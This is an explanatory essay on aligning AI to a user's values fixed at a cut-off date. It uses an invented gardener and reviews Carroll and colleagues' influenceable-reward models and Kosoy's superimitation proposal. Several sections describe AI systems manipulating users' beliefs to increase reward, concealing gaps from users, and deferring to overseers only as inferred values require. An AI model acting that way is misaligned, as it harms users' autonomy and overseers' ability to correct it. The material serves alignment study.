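# Preferences about an AI that its user held before the AI existed

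## Which values are fixed, and what they leave open

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. Much of the field treats those values as fixed, so that a machine can learn them and then pursue them. But people change their minds, and an AI they talk to every day can be one cause. Some proposals therefore have the AI serve the values that its user (a person or group) held at a chosen moment, the cut-off. Nothing the user does or becomes after the cut-off changes the values the AI serves. Designers usually place the cut-off at the point where the AI begins to influence the user.

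The user formed their values from before the cut-off in a life without the AI, so those values may include no concept of the AI, what it can do or the world it would create. The AI still has to act on them in that world.

### Basic terms

Mara, an invented user, cares about two things: her garden and her neighbours' health. In March she switches on a machine that will act for her, so March is her cut-off.

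In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) counts any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal as an agent, so Mara and her machine both qualify. An agent's policy is a rule for what it would do after every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. Mara covers her tomatoes when frost comes in May, and this is part of her policy even in a year without a late frost. Her policy also includes whatever she would do if the river reached her door.

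A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show where these numbers come from. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. To find Bangkok's, we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The numbers only place options relative to one another. Lisbon wasn't compared, so it has no number, and nobody can work one out from the other three.

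The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns values to, here three cities and the lotteries between them. A domain can include things the agent never observes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) gives the example of the number of people with malaria, and objects to theories of agency in which utility depends only on what the agent observes. This matters to Mara because a machine that improved only what she sees over the fence could do well by moving sick neighbours out of sight.

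Last, an ontology is the set of objects, states and events an agent uses to describe the world. Mara's includes slugs, frost, coughs, doctors and the family at number nine. Agents normally build the domain of their utility function from their ontology, so anything missing from the ontology is also missing from the domain.

### Why anyone would fix values at a cut-off

An AI that serves whatever its user currently wants can score higher by changing what the user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes the material and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores every further showing at +100. The total is 0 after two showings and 100 after three, so an AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them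 will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for users who can have only two reward functions and cannot go back from the second to the first. If the second allows a higher long-run average reward than the AI could ever get under the first, an AI with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the switch. Scoring every showing by Bob's original values removes this incentive in his case, because each showing then subtracts 100 from the total. Kosoy gives the same reason for including a cut-off in superimitation, a proposal that an AI infer a user's goals from the user's program and pursue them better than the user could. An AI that looks only at the user's past, Kosoy writes, has "no perverse incentive to modify the user".

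*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists experimental evidence that AI systems can move people in this way. People who wrote alongside an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic facts about the person it was arguing with. Short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that last change, but the cut-off treats good and bad influence alike, which is a weakness. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob's case, where the influence can look desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same.

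The cut-off has other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when his AI arrives, an AI that serves his initial values will keep him a believer and pull him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The cut-off also doesn't stop the AI from changing the user for other reasons. In their example, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI serving that ambition coaxes him into the life, which he turns out to hate, with a reward of −10 per step. The AI goes on encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. These flaws don't rule out a cut-off, since Carroll and colleagues find problems with all eight objectives they compare.

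Tomašev and colleagues support the lock-in worry with a simulation. Each assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V, updates it by the rule M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t), and pulls the user toward it with a force α(M − V). A cut-off is the case λ = 0, where the record never changes. They find that a strong, unvarying pull keeps people from adapting when circumstances shift. This result comes partly from the set-up. Utility in the model falls as values move away from an optimum set by the environment, so any anchor lowers utility once the environment moves. The simulation also concerns the values people hold, whereas a cut-off governs the values the machine serves. Mara could in principle change a great deal while her machine keeps serving the values she held in March. A cut-off corresponds to the first of two options that Lang (2025) describes for a personal AI adviser in *Dropping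 Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*: keeping the values its user set out with ("drop anchor") or following the user's present ones ("chase the horizon").

All of this assumes that the anchored values cover every situation that arises, which isn't guaranteed for a real person. The formal model of Carroll and colleagues ensures it by construction, because each reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, including states that only the AI could bring about.

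### Three questions for Mara's machine

A gap is a question about the AI, its actions or its world that the user's values at the cut-off do not settle as they stand. Mara's machine encounters one gap of each kind.

Mara's earlier preferences leave open whether the AI may copy or rewrite itself. She sharpens a spade when it goes blunt and buys another when it breaks, but she has never owned a tool that could make more of itself or change how it works. She is unlikely to have weighed whether getting more weeding done is a reason to allow more copies.

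Mara's values cover gossip and prying, but she never had to decide whether a machine may run detailed simulations of people in order to plan. This gap concerns the actions available to the machine. Suppose it is planning how to persuade the man at number four to see a doctor. It could model him roughly, as Mara does when she imagines the conversation. It could also run a model so detailed that the model might have experiences of its own, try two hundred approaches on it, and then delete it.

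Her values don't settle whether it would be good for the machine to make a simulated town where her neighbours live on as uploads. An upload is a person's mind running as a program on a computer. The uploads would never fall ill, but it is an open question whether they would be her neighbours and whether "health" is a word for what they would have.

Philosophers of decision make a similar distinction. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat invasive prickly pear cactus. She can fail to consider an outcome, such as the moth turning to native plants and becoming a pest itself, or an option, such as a targeted chemical. Steele and Stefánsson mostly set unawareness of options aside because unawareness of outcomes is difficult enough. It is harder to set aside for Mara's machine because, while the conservationist chooses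 from her own options, the machine has options that were never open to Mara, and she had no occasion to form a view of them.

Their book also distinguishes two ways awareness can grow. Awareness grows when an agent comes to consider possibilities it had never conceived, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy has considered only whether the rent will rise. When she realises that the landlord might sell, her awareness grows by expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with all the old ones. When she then realises that interest rates might change, it grows by refinement, because she splits possibilities she already had into finer ones. The distinction matters a lot for the uploads. If living as an upload is one way of being alive and well, the new possibility refines an old one, and the machine can start from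 the value Mara already put on healthy neighbours. If it is neither living nor dying as she understood them, the case is an expansion and the machine has no such starting point. Her March values don't determine which it is, so even the choice between expansion and refinement is a gap.

### No concept, a false belief, no settled preference

Values can fail to settle a question in three conditions that look alike from outside. Each calls for a different response.

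Sometimes the user has no concept of the thing. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the country's contribution to climate change played no part in the decision. Scientists had described the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By that definition, an absent-minded person and one who lacks the idea altogether are both unaware, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone could draw a sharp line between the two.

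A false belief is another matter. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, separate being unaware of something from being certain that it is false, and a mere question tells them apart. Ask Mara whether a simulated person could suffer. If the thought had never crossed her mind, it has now, and her unawareness is over. If she was already certain that a simulation is a table of numbers with nobody in it, the question leaves her as certain as before. Suppose she is wrong. Then her values do reach the case, because she is against hurting people and is mistaken only about whether this hurts someone. The machine can correct the fact and keep the value. (It would first have to know the fact, and whether a simulation can feel anything is itself in dispute.)

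Or Mara may understand the simulated town fully and still have no settled preference about it. She has read novels about uploads and her beliefs about them are true, but she neither ranks the simulated town against the real one nor thinks them equally good. Preferences that leave a pair uncompared in this way are called incomplete. In a plainer example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not require such comparisons. Most decision theorists ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other rules, such as transitivity (if B is at least as good as A, and C as B, then C is at least as good as A). There is usually more than one way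 to do this, so the requirement does not determine how Mara should compare the two towns.

An AI could easily overlook this condition. Some economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, and under that definition preferences are always complete, because a person facing a choice has to take one option or another. An AI that inferred Mara's values from her choices alone would find a preference wherever she had been forced to pick. Summing up a person's values with a utility function encourages the same mistake because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, it assumes that those values always trade off against each other and that the resulting preferences are complete.

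Asking Mara what she prefers can create a preference she didn't already have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which people form their preferences on the spot. Patients view a treatment more favorably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, though the two descriptions are equivalent. Making a choice also changes what people like afterwards, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. This is a problem for using interviews to fill gaps, because preferences are weakest there.

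Few gaps are total, because everyone who switches on an AI already has some idea of what an AI is. By March, Mara has heard people argue about AI on the radio, knows that programs can be copied, and has seen a film in which a dead man talks from a screen. Vague ideas like these may cause more difficulty than having none, because it is hard to judge how much weight to give the answers they produce. If she said in February, as she left the film, that she would hate to live in a computer, the remark is real evidence from before the cut-off, but she was talking about herself and a film rather than about an AI.

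### Two ways to fail

The first danger is what De Blanc named an ontological crisis, in which an agent adopts a new ontology and its old utility function no longer refers to anything in it. Mara's machine may come to describe the world using a physics that has no terms for "neighbour" or "garden". Her values would then refer to nothing, all plans would be equally good, and the machine would have no reason to water the beans.

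The other danger is that something besides the user supplies the missing part, which is harder to spot because the machine keeps working. Suppose Mara has twelve neighbours, and an outcome's score is the garden's mark out of ten plus the number of neighbours in good health. An ordinary plan gives a garden worth 8 and nine healthy neighbours, for a total of 17. The upload plan keeps the garden at 8 and puts all twelve neighbours into the simulated town. If an upload counts as a healthy neighbour, the plan scores 20 and the machine should carry it out. If an upload counts as a dead neighbour, the plan scores 8 and the machine should reject it. Mara's March values are the same in both calculations, so the decision depends entirely on a counting rule that she never gave.

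Somebody has to write such a rule, or the machine has to arrive at one. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes a simple version of this problem. A learning program steers a spacecraft and has explored only its home planet. Its value function, which records how good each state is, covers only the states it knows. The designer provides an "expansion strategy" that extends the function to new states when the program discovers them. A poor first guess may not matter much for an explorer, since it can visit the new states and learn their value. Mara's machine has less chance to correct a poor guess, because her reaction to the simulated town would come after March, and the cut-off exists to keep such later reactions out of the values the machine serves.

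The machine may also notice a gap that Mara cannot, and the better-informed side does not always have a reason to mention it. Francetich and Schipper model a buyer who hires a contractor but is unaware of some of the costs he might have. He can tell her about more of them before she offers terms. If she has overlooked only high costs, contractors with those costs speak up, because otherwise she will offer them nothing they can accept. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them, whatever his own costs are. An AI need not have a contractor's motives, but its designers still cannot assume that it would have told Mara about the gap.

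A rough way to check where an answer came from is to keep Mara as she was in March and vary everything else, including the designer, the programming language, and the order of the questions. If the verdict on the simulated town changes, at least part of it came from something other than Mara. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence that it came from her, because every designer might have made the same assumption.

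## Superimitation: inferring values from the user's past program

Superimitation is one attempt to keep designers' assumptions out of Mara's values by taking the values from Mara herself, as she was in March. It treats a person as a program. The AI works out which program the user was at the cut-off and infers the goals that best explain it.

Kosoy first described the proposal in 2022 as PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). She revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where she called it physicalist superimitation, and has since renamed it computational superimitation (COSI). Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims for a machine that does as well as the person it studies, or better only because it makes fewer random mistakes. A superimitator should do significantly better than the person. If Mara spreads newspaper over her tomatoes on cold nights,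 an imitator will do the same, but a superimitator will infer that she wants the tomatoes to survive and may build a cold frame.

The proposal has six steps:

1. Find which programs the universe runs.
2. Find which of those programs are agents.
3. Find the precursors, meaning the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.
4. Pick out the user.
5. Infer the user's utility function.
6. Choose the policy that does best by that utility function.

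The AI doesn't know which universe it is in, so it takes the first five steps separately under each hypothesis it considers possible. The steps define what the AI should optimise. Kosoy doesn't expect a real machine to carry them out literally, but hopes that some practical algorithm, still unknown, could approximate the result.

### Which programs are agents

An AI that only watched Mara would never see what she would do in situations that don't arise. It would also have to decide where Mara stops and her surroundings begin. Her inputs could be the light on her retinas or the signals at the surface of her brain, and her inner monologue may or may not count as behaviour. Even with that boundary settled, an AI that tracked her muscles through sensors could end up imitating the sensors instead of her.

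Superimitation starts from the whole universe and looks for Mara among the programs it runs. The theory behind this step comes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a computer tests a huge number, finds that it is prime, and lights a lamp. If the test had come out the other way, the lamp would be dark, so the universe is running the test.

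Most running programs are not agents. To find the ones that are, PreDCA scores how well a program serves a possible goal. Let G be the program, U a utility function and π a policy drawn at random from some baseline collection. Then

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[π does at least as well on U as G's own policy].

The score is 8 if one random policy in 256 does as well as G, and 10 if one in 1,024 does. Each extra point halves the share of random policies that do as well as G.

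A high score, g(G|U), isn't enough to make something an agent, because any object scores high on some goal. A table, for example, scores extremely high on the goal of being exactly the table it is. Kosoy therefore measures agency as g(G|U) − K(U), where K(U) is the description complexity of the goal, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Specifying the table's goal takes a complete description of the table, so subtracting K(U) cancels the table's high score.

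The same two numbers also tell the AI which utility function to attribute to the agent. Each candidate U gets a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[π does at least as well on U as G's own policy],

which equals 2 raised to the power of the surplus. Here are three candidates for Mara, with far smaller numbers than a real person would need.

| Candidate goal | K (bits) | Random policies that do as well | g | Weight |
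|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1: a thriving garden and healthy neighbours | 5 | 1 in 256 | 8 | 8 |
| U2: the same, with special rules for Tuesdays and for beans | 14 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1/16 |
| Do exactly what Mara does | 1,000 | 1 in 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

U2 fits Mara's behaviour four times as tightly as U1, but its nine extra bits divide its weight by 512. U1's weight is therefore 128 times U2's. K depends on the programming language, so this ratio does too.

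The last row matters because an AI that adopted it would copy Mara's mistakes along with everything else. Every agent is perfect at doing what it does, so this goal always fits. Stating it, however, takes a description of Mara's entire policy, here 1,000 bits. The baseline in the table favours simple policies: one that takes n bits to describe comes up with a probability of about 2^(−n). A random draw therefore hits on Mara's policy with a probability of about 2^(−1,000), the two terms cancel, and the copying goal gets a weight of about 1 however complicated Mara is. U1 beats it by 8 to 1. (U2 loses to it, which means that U2 costs more to state than it explains.)

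The outcome depends on the baseline. Suppose the designers draw all policies with equal probability, and Mara makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices. A random policy then matches all her choices with probability 2^(−5,000), and the copying goal gets a weight of 2^4,000. U1 could beat that only if fewer than one random policy in 2^4,005 did as well on U1 as Mara's policy, so she would have to garden almost without error. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel favour the simplicity baseline, which avoids this problem, but somebody still chooses that baseline for Mara before the AI has inferred anything about her.

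The 2023 version replaces the random draw. For a policy π, the new score is the maximum, over utility functions U and programming languages M, of

K(the simplest policy that does at least as well as π on U) − K(U, M).

M fixes the agent's starting beliefs, so the AI looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that together explain the agent's behavior. It needs both because Mara would also cover her tomatoes on a mild night if she wrongly expected frost. Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A goal that just copies the policy scores badly here too, because it takes as many bits to state as the policy itself. Kosoy leaves open whether this score and a version that uses random draws always agree up to a constant.

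### From precursors to the user

The universe runs many agents, and most of them should have no say in what the AI does. PreDCA considers only precursors, which are agents that could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. Mara is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. So is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth in time.

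The test doesn't work when a hypothesis treats Mara's choice as certain. If the hypothesis implies that she switches the machine on, supposing that she doesn't contradicts it, and there is nothing left to evaluate. Kosoy suggests running the test on slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave the choice open. When she proposed PreDCA, she listed possible conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

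The test excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does. Otherwise, the AI could create a new agent with easily satisfied values and make that agent its user.

The definition also gives some evidence about the gaps in Mara's values, because a precursor has already made one choice about the AI, which was to let it exist. Mara's values in March may never have covered machines that copy themselves, but she did switch one on. A utility function under which this was a terrible move will fit her policy worse than one under which it was sensible. This evidence is weak because her choice depended on what she thought the machine would do. A precursor can also let the machine exist without having any view of it, as the cat did.

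The method still has to exclude precursors such as aliens and cats. In 2022 Kosoy wanted to classify precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant, using their agency scores, their computing resources and a rough model of humans drawn from neuroscience. The malign class was meant to handle hypotheses in which the AI lives in a simulation that other agents run to steer it. The AI would discard any hypothesis that contained a malign precursor. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, and said that it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

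*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on closeness. Suppose the AI starts running in a room with the user, who can read everything it prints on a terminal while it watches through a camera. Its outputs affect what the user sees, and the user's actions soon affect what it sees. No other agent has such a short causal loop with the AI in its early history. One way to measure closeness is to calculate how much an agent's later observations would reveal about the AI's actions if those actions were random. By this measure, Mara, who sees every character from the keyboard, is closer to the AI than the man at number four, who sees nothing until she tells him.

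If a hypothesis yields no user, or more than one, the AI discards it. Kosoy warns that designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and keep other agents out of the room. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with an insect. She leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader.

Because the designers arrange the room, they have a great deal of control over whose values the AI serves. Deciding whose values it serves is a much smaller intrusion than choosing the values themselves, and the designers would have to decide this under any of the proposals for serving a user.

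### The whole policy at the cut-off

Causality also determines the cut-off. The AI imitates only Mara as she was before its actions first affected what she observes, so it gains nothing by changing her afterwards. This raises the lock-in worry again, because if she changes her mind in June, the change counts only as far as her March values allow for it.

This leaves the AI with much more than a record of the past, because a program also determines how the user would have responded to other inputs. Suppose Mara receives one of four possible inputs each day. After ten days, the record contains her responses to ten sequences of inputs: the first day's, the first two days', and so on. Her program determines a response to each of the 1,398,100 possible sequences of one to ten days.

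Some of these sequences concern the machine. In one, a visitor explains the simulated town over tea, answers all Mara's questions and asks her to sign the neighbours up. No such visitor came before March, so the record contains no reaction to the town, but Mara's program as of March still determines what she would have done. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that, because agents are programs, imitating only the user's past "still allows access to the user's entire policy". Superimitation's main answer to gaps in the record is therefore that the AI can use what Mara would have done on meeting a question she never considered.

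Kosoy also expects the policy to include some of a person's inner life, which she suspects a mature version of the theory would treat as an exchange of inputs and outputs with an internal computer. Mara's response to the visitor would then include what she thinks as she picks up the pen, such as whether she pictures the family at number nine or a set of moving dolls. The theory could therefore infer different values for two people who both sign.

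The answer is strong because it takes the missing material from the user's past self. But deriving a verdict on the town from Mara's program is difficult for several reasons.

The AI first has to find the right program. Many programs would have done everything that Mara did up to March, and they could differ about the visitor. Knowledge of her brain would rule out many of them. Among those left, PreDCA (2022) picks the one with the largest agency surplus, which favors a program with tidier goals than Mara may have had. In 2023, Kosoy suggested using description complexity to break ties between equivalent programs.

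A response to an input is not itself a judgment of value. Mara might sign because she finds the visitor charming, or because she wants to finish before the tea gets cold. Her policy includes her responses to both fair and slick explanations. Kanwal and Tran discuss patients who like a treatment more when a doctor quotes its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, and those patients' policies include both reactions. If Mara would sign under one description of the town and refuse under an equivalent one, those two responses give little support to either way of counting uploads. The choice between candidate goals then depends more on their length, and more than one utility function may fit her equally well.

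The user's program from before the AI existed still includes how he would respond to the AI's influence, which the cut-off was meant to exclude. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until his AI shows him one, and after that he wants more. His earlier program already determines both his response to the first theory and his behaviour once he believes it. The inference therefore has to fit a single utility function to Bob before and after the change, or give priority to one of them. Kosoy discusses the related problem of people whose preferences vary over time. She writes that the framework may need an extension to handle them, or that a person's successive selves may cooperate so well that they behave as one agent. She prefers to start with the simplest model, a unified agent, and keep it until it clearly fails.

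She gives a similar answer to the objection that people don't have utility functions. She argues that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have more or less definite values. Astronomers likewise find it useful to speak of the sun's centre of mass, although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This defends using a utility function as an approximation, but it doesn't help when Mara has no settled preference. Superimitation as Kosoy specifies it will rank the simulated town against the real one even if Mara had no preference between them.

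### Acting on the inferred values

In the last step, the AI picks the policy with the highest expected utility across all its hypotheses, counting the utility of the user it finds under each one. Suppose Mara's machine assigns probability 0.6 to a hypothesis on which her program treats uploads as neighbours, and 0.3 to one on which it doesn't. The machine discards the remaining hypothesis, which has probability 0.1 and no user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated town scores 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, for a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63. A new clinic scores 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 0.66, so the machine builds the clinic.

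If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, the town would win by 0.72 to 0.65. The rule therefore hedges between possible Maras, but it includes no special caution about irreversible plans. Kosoy acknowledged in 2022 that once such an AI is confident about its user's values, it will defer to the user only as far as those values require. The calculation also assumes that the two utility functions share a scale, and PreDCA had no fixed method for giving them one. The 2023 account adds an optional step in which the possible users bargain. If they fail to agree, the outcome is the policy from the simpler rule.

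Kosoy considers an AI aligned when it optimises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. Kosoy argues that this need not lock in Mara's mistakes, because the AI starts from Mara's beliefs and then sees more evidence. If Mara thought it unlikely that simulated people can suffer, the AI can learn otherwise. But if she was certain that they can't, an AI that reasoned from her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability would stay certain whatever evidence it saw.

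Outdoing Mara is difficult for another reason. Kosoy writes that the AI can presumably infer a utility function exactly only if the agent is perfect, and nobody can improve on a perfect agent. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred goals could cancel out the gains from better planning. The AI therefore needs some definite advantage over its user.

One possibility is to give the AI more actions and observations. In Kosoy's formal version, a map then assigns each of the AI's actions to one of the user's, and the AI scores its actions as if the user had taken the corresponding ones. For Mara's machine, this map would have to cover copying itself. Mara's values easily allow copying if it corresponds to buying a second spade, but they may not if it corresponds to inviting a stranger to live on the street. Whoever writes the map would therefore be answering the question that Mara's values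 left open. Kosoy also objects that an AI could arrange to have the experiences of a person enjoying themselves, which is very different from that person having them. She hopes that a better theory of what utility functions are about will remove this problem.

She prefers to give the AI better hardware, so it can run calculations that the user would run slowly or not at all. This is closer to what people mean by greater intelligence, and it depends less on a table of matching actions.

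### Evidence that someone could erase or fake

The AI never observes the time before it existed, so it has to reconstruct Mara as she was in March from evidence such as photographs and the things she bought for her house. If someone destroyed that evidence or planted false evidence, the AI might act on values she didn't have.

One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would find out about a fire or a forgery, because physical events are so interconnected that either would leave traces. The AI should correct its false beliefs about the past as its model of the world improves. If it can't, it is less capable and therefore less dangerous, since an AI with a poor grasp of the world would be easy to switch off.

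This works better against forgery than against the loss of evidence. A forger has to make the false evidence consistent with everything else the AI can check. Someone who blows up a building doesn't have to fake anything, and may destroy more information than anyone could recover from other sources. Nobody has shown how much information would survive. An AI could also be very good at planning for June while knowing little about Mara in February, so ignorance of the past wouldn't necessarily make it harmless.

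The reconstruction is harder because it requires access to Mara's whole policy, including how she would have acted in situations she never faced. Her actions before March left receipts and photographs, but the only trace of what she would have done if a visitor had described the simulated town was in the structure of her brain, which has kept changing since.

At least the machine has no incentive to tamper with the evidence. Burning her letters would not change the utility function she had in March, and would only leave the machine with less information about it.

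### What is proved and what is informal

The theorems in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* concern the theory's foundations. Kosoy and Appel prove that their method for identifying running programs always yields an answer, and that the answer becomes more precise in a consistent way as a hypothesis becomes more detailed. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, the theory gives the same results as the usual picture of an agent separate from its environment. These results cover finite sets. Kosoy and Appel call their definition of what would happen under a different policy tentative, and they defer a proof that agents can reach arbitrarily high values of g.

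Kosoy says she knows little about the 2023 agency score beyond a few properties that are easy to check, such as that no computable policy can score much more than its own description length. She also conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function, apart from certain harmless changes, but according to a later edit, the conjecture is false as stated.

Superimitation itself has no theorem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as an informal approach to creating a rigorous protocol, and proposes moving from the informal model to a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic one, and finally a working system. The argument that such an AI would be safe also depends on an informal conjecture that two agents of the kind the theory describes will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start from similar beliefs and share most of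 their evidence. If this is true and people are agents of that kind, Mara's machine can't come to believe something about its situation that she would have rejected on the same evidence. Kosoy thinks it is unclear whether people are agents of that kind.

Critics of PreDCA also objected that a real AI can't examine every hypothesis about the universe, so it will use shortcuts, and its search could favour hypotheses or procedures that serve some goal other than the user's. Kosoy answers that the AI would use a learning algorithm that is proven, or at least conjectured on good evidence, to converge on the right hypothesis. This moves the difficulty to learning theory, where her group now does most of its work.

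### CORAL's current work

The group is the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a team of two, herself and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. Their funders included the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised none. She describes superimitation as "one candidate approach" to alignment and lists more general subjects as the group's main focus, such as how learning algorithms exploit the fact that the world is made of reusable parts.

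Kosoy's 2026 papers are about predicting sequences of symbols. They are relevant to superimitation because the formulas for agency and for the weight of a utility function both use K, which no algorithm can compute in general. Kosoy expects to eventually replace K with a complexity measure that real computers can handle, and the papers offer candidates for simple cases.

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms for highly repetitive sequences, with a proved limit on how many mistakes they make. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) adds an algorithm for a broader measure of complexity, the number of equations needed to determine a sequence. Each equation either fixes one symbol or sets two evenly spaced series of symbols equal. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs three equations at any length: the first symbol is 0, the second is 1, and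 every later symbol equals the one two places before it. The number of mistakes this algorithm makes is at most a constant times the number of equations times the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a million alternating symbols, that is a constant times about 60.

In September, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) showed that a narrower measure allows a faster algorithm that needs much less memory on highly structured sequences. Kosoy leaves open whether the trade-off between speed and breadth is unavoidable. The results are rigorous, and few earlier methods combine efficiency with guarantees of this kind for rich classes of sequences. But a sequence that repeats exactly is much simpler than a person's policy, and the algorithms predict symbols rather than infer goals.

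In 2026, Kosoy responded to a worry that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly, and then build a superintelligence. Speaking for herself and CORAL, though not necessarily for Appel, she said she hopes to build one based on COSI or a successor, but only after the theory is far more developed. By then, the group should have reduced its assumptions to as simple a core as possible, compared them with findings from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and built scaled-down models and examined their inner workings. Waiting for stronger evidence must also have become infeasible, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. CORAL would support a global moratorium that applied to its own work. Without one, she doesn't commit the group to waiting for an academic consensus,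 which she expects never to come.

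## Two sets of values that agree on everything before the AI

Superimitation picks a goal by weighing how well it fits the user's program against how long it takes to state. Two goals can fit everything Mara did before March equally well and still differ on the simulated town. The choice between them then depends only on their lengths, which depend on a programming language that Mara did not choose.

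### A difference of three bits

Mara might have either of two goals. The plain goal is a thriving garden and healthy neighbours. The bodily goal is the same, except that the neighbours must be healthy in living bodies. Before March all her neighbours had living bodies, so whatever she did for one goal, such as carrying soup to number nine, served the other equally.

Suppose the words "in living bodies" take three extra bits to encode. Both goals fit equally well, so the plain goal gets 2^3 = 8 times the weight of the bodily goal, and their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The upload plan scored 20 if uploads count as healthy neighbours and 8 if they don't, while the ordinary plan scored 17. The upload plan's expected score is 8/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 8 ≈ 18.7, which is more than 17, so the machine builds the town.

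The same goals can also be written in a language whose basic word for a person means a living human body. Counting uploads takes an extra clause in this language, so the plain goal, which counts them, is the longer one. If it is three bits longer, the upload plan's expected score drops to 1/9 × 20 + 8/9 × 8 ≈ 9.3, and the machine leaves the neighbours where they are. The machine chooses the upload plan only if the plain goal has a probability above 3/4. That probability is 4/5 if the plain goal is two bits shorter than the other goal, but only 2/3 if it is one bit shorter.

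In most uses of this kind of inference, the choice of language hardly matters in the long run. Two languages can disagree about the length of a description by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, and with enough data the fit outweighs that constant. More data doesn't help here, because every further observation of Mara before March fits both goals equally. Another forty years of such observations would leave the odds at 8 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also point out, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

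*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises the same worry. Kosoy thinks a rock has no canonical utility function, but expects that changing the language would matter less for a strongly agentic policy. However, this case would not be settled even if Mara had been a more skilful neighbour, because she would still have served both goals at once.

### Rewards that fit the past and fail elsewhere

Two fields have studied this problem for decades. Computer scientists call inferring rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and economists estimate the same kind of model under the name dynamic discrete choice. Both fields usually assume that an agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

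Even for such an agent, acting in a world whose workings the observer knows, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", according to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). A potential gives each state a number, which is added to the agent's reward when it enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Suppose Mara knocks on the door of the man at number four, and he then goes to a doctor. Give the state "he has seen a doctor" a potential of 10. Ignoring any discount for delay, the altered reward is 10 higher for the knock and 10 lower at the next step, so the total is unchanged and Mara acts the same way.

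If the man stops going to doctors, the two rewards no longer agree. An agent that follows the altered reward still gets 10 for each knock, never loses it later, and keeps knocking all day.

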